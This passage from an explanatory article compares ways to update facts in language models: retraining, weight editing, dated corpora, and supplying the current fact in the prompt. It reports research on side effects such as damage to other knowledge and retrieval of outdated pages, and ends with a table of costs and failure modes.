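The evidence that updating a popular fact does more damage is weaker. The pattern was clear in Qwen3.5-9B but uneven in the other models. A later breakdown by the same team points the other way: without any protection, updates to popular facts made 80.5% of the tested answers wrong, compared with 85.1% for rare facts. Each figure covers only ten updated facts and averages the rates at the five distances. Rare facts have few immediate neighbors to test, but leaving out immediate neighbors doesn't reverse the order (78% for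 popular facts and 81% for rare ones). Even updating an obscure company's chief executive may not be safe.

To reduce the damage, Zhang and colleagues penalized the updated model when its probabilities on 100 popular questions moved away from the original model's. In Qwen3.5-9B, this lowered the average failure rate from 79.8% to 68.0%, compared with 74.7% when they used random questions and 71.6% when they used rare ones. The penalty helped much more in one test on public benchmarks, where the rate fell from 89.7% to 41.4%. In most tests, though, the model still lost more than half of the answers.

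These rates may overstate the risk of ordinary updates. The new facts were false and contradicted much of what the models knew, and the researchers taught each one through many questions about the same relation. Broader training can do less damage to what a model already knows. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports that continuing pre-training on newer text can update a model's knowledge without catastrophic forgetting, the sudden loss of earlier learning. O'Neill and colleagues found that training on varied text damaged earlier facts less than training on one repeated statement.

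The order in which a model first learned its facts also affects how well they can be edited later. Zhao and Zhu applied four weight editors to two small models trained on the same biographies, one with the recent records in chronological order and the other with everything shuffled. Edits to the model trained on ordered records damaged up to 63% fewer other facts and needed up to 46% less computation.

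### Supplying the current fact in the prompt

A user can avoid all this training by pasting the press release about Tait into the prompt. The weights don't change, so the update can't damage the model's knowledge of other facts, and the user can replace the text when it goes out of date. Corrections also work better in the prompt than in training. In the negation experiments, a warning usually worked when it appeared in the prompt but had almost no effect when the model was trained on it.

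A search program may retrieve an outdated mirror instead of the intended version, and the dates attached to its results can mislead the model. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (2026) describes an experiment with five language models and two revisions of each of 595 Wikipedia pages. Changing only the collection dates assigned to the revisions changed the models' answers. A model that favors the version with the later collection date will choose the outdated mirror if the crawler collected it last.

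The model may also ignore the text it receives, and Dey and colleagues found that how often it does so depends on the kind of fact. Even a model that accepts the supplied fact may abandon it when a user challenges it, as happened with Slocum and colleagues' prompted models. Those models had been given false claims, however, and a model might be less likely to abandon a true one.

### Choosing between the remedies

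| Remedy | What it needs | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates in training text | Reliable dates for the content, mixed years and dated questions | Preparing the corpus and training on it | Wrong dates create new conflicts, and errors from the same year remain |
| Warnings on false or old pages | Access to the pages before training | Low for a banner, higher for rewriting sentences | The model learns the claim and disregards the warning |
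| New documents for the intended version | A model whose weights the developer can train | Tens of thousands of documents per fact in the main study | Implausible facts don't hold, and other knowledge may suffer |
| Direct weight editing | Access to the weights and a precise statement of the change | Little computation per fact | The new answer doesn't carry over to related tasks |
| Current fact in the prompt | The right document every time someone asks | Searching and processing extra text for each question | The search returns an old page, or the model ignores the right one |

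For a fact that changes often, putting the current version in the prompt is usually best, because any answer stored in the weights will soon be out of date again. This is also the only remedy for someone who uses a commercial model and can't change its training. Further training makes more sense for a stable fact that the model needs in many tasks.

Failures are also easier to notice with some remedies than with others. A user can read an outdated page in the prompt and replace it. But a developer who teaches a model Tait's name and then asks only about Tarnbrook Pumps will get the right answer, even if the update has damaged what the model knows about other companies.
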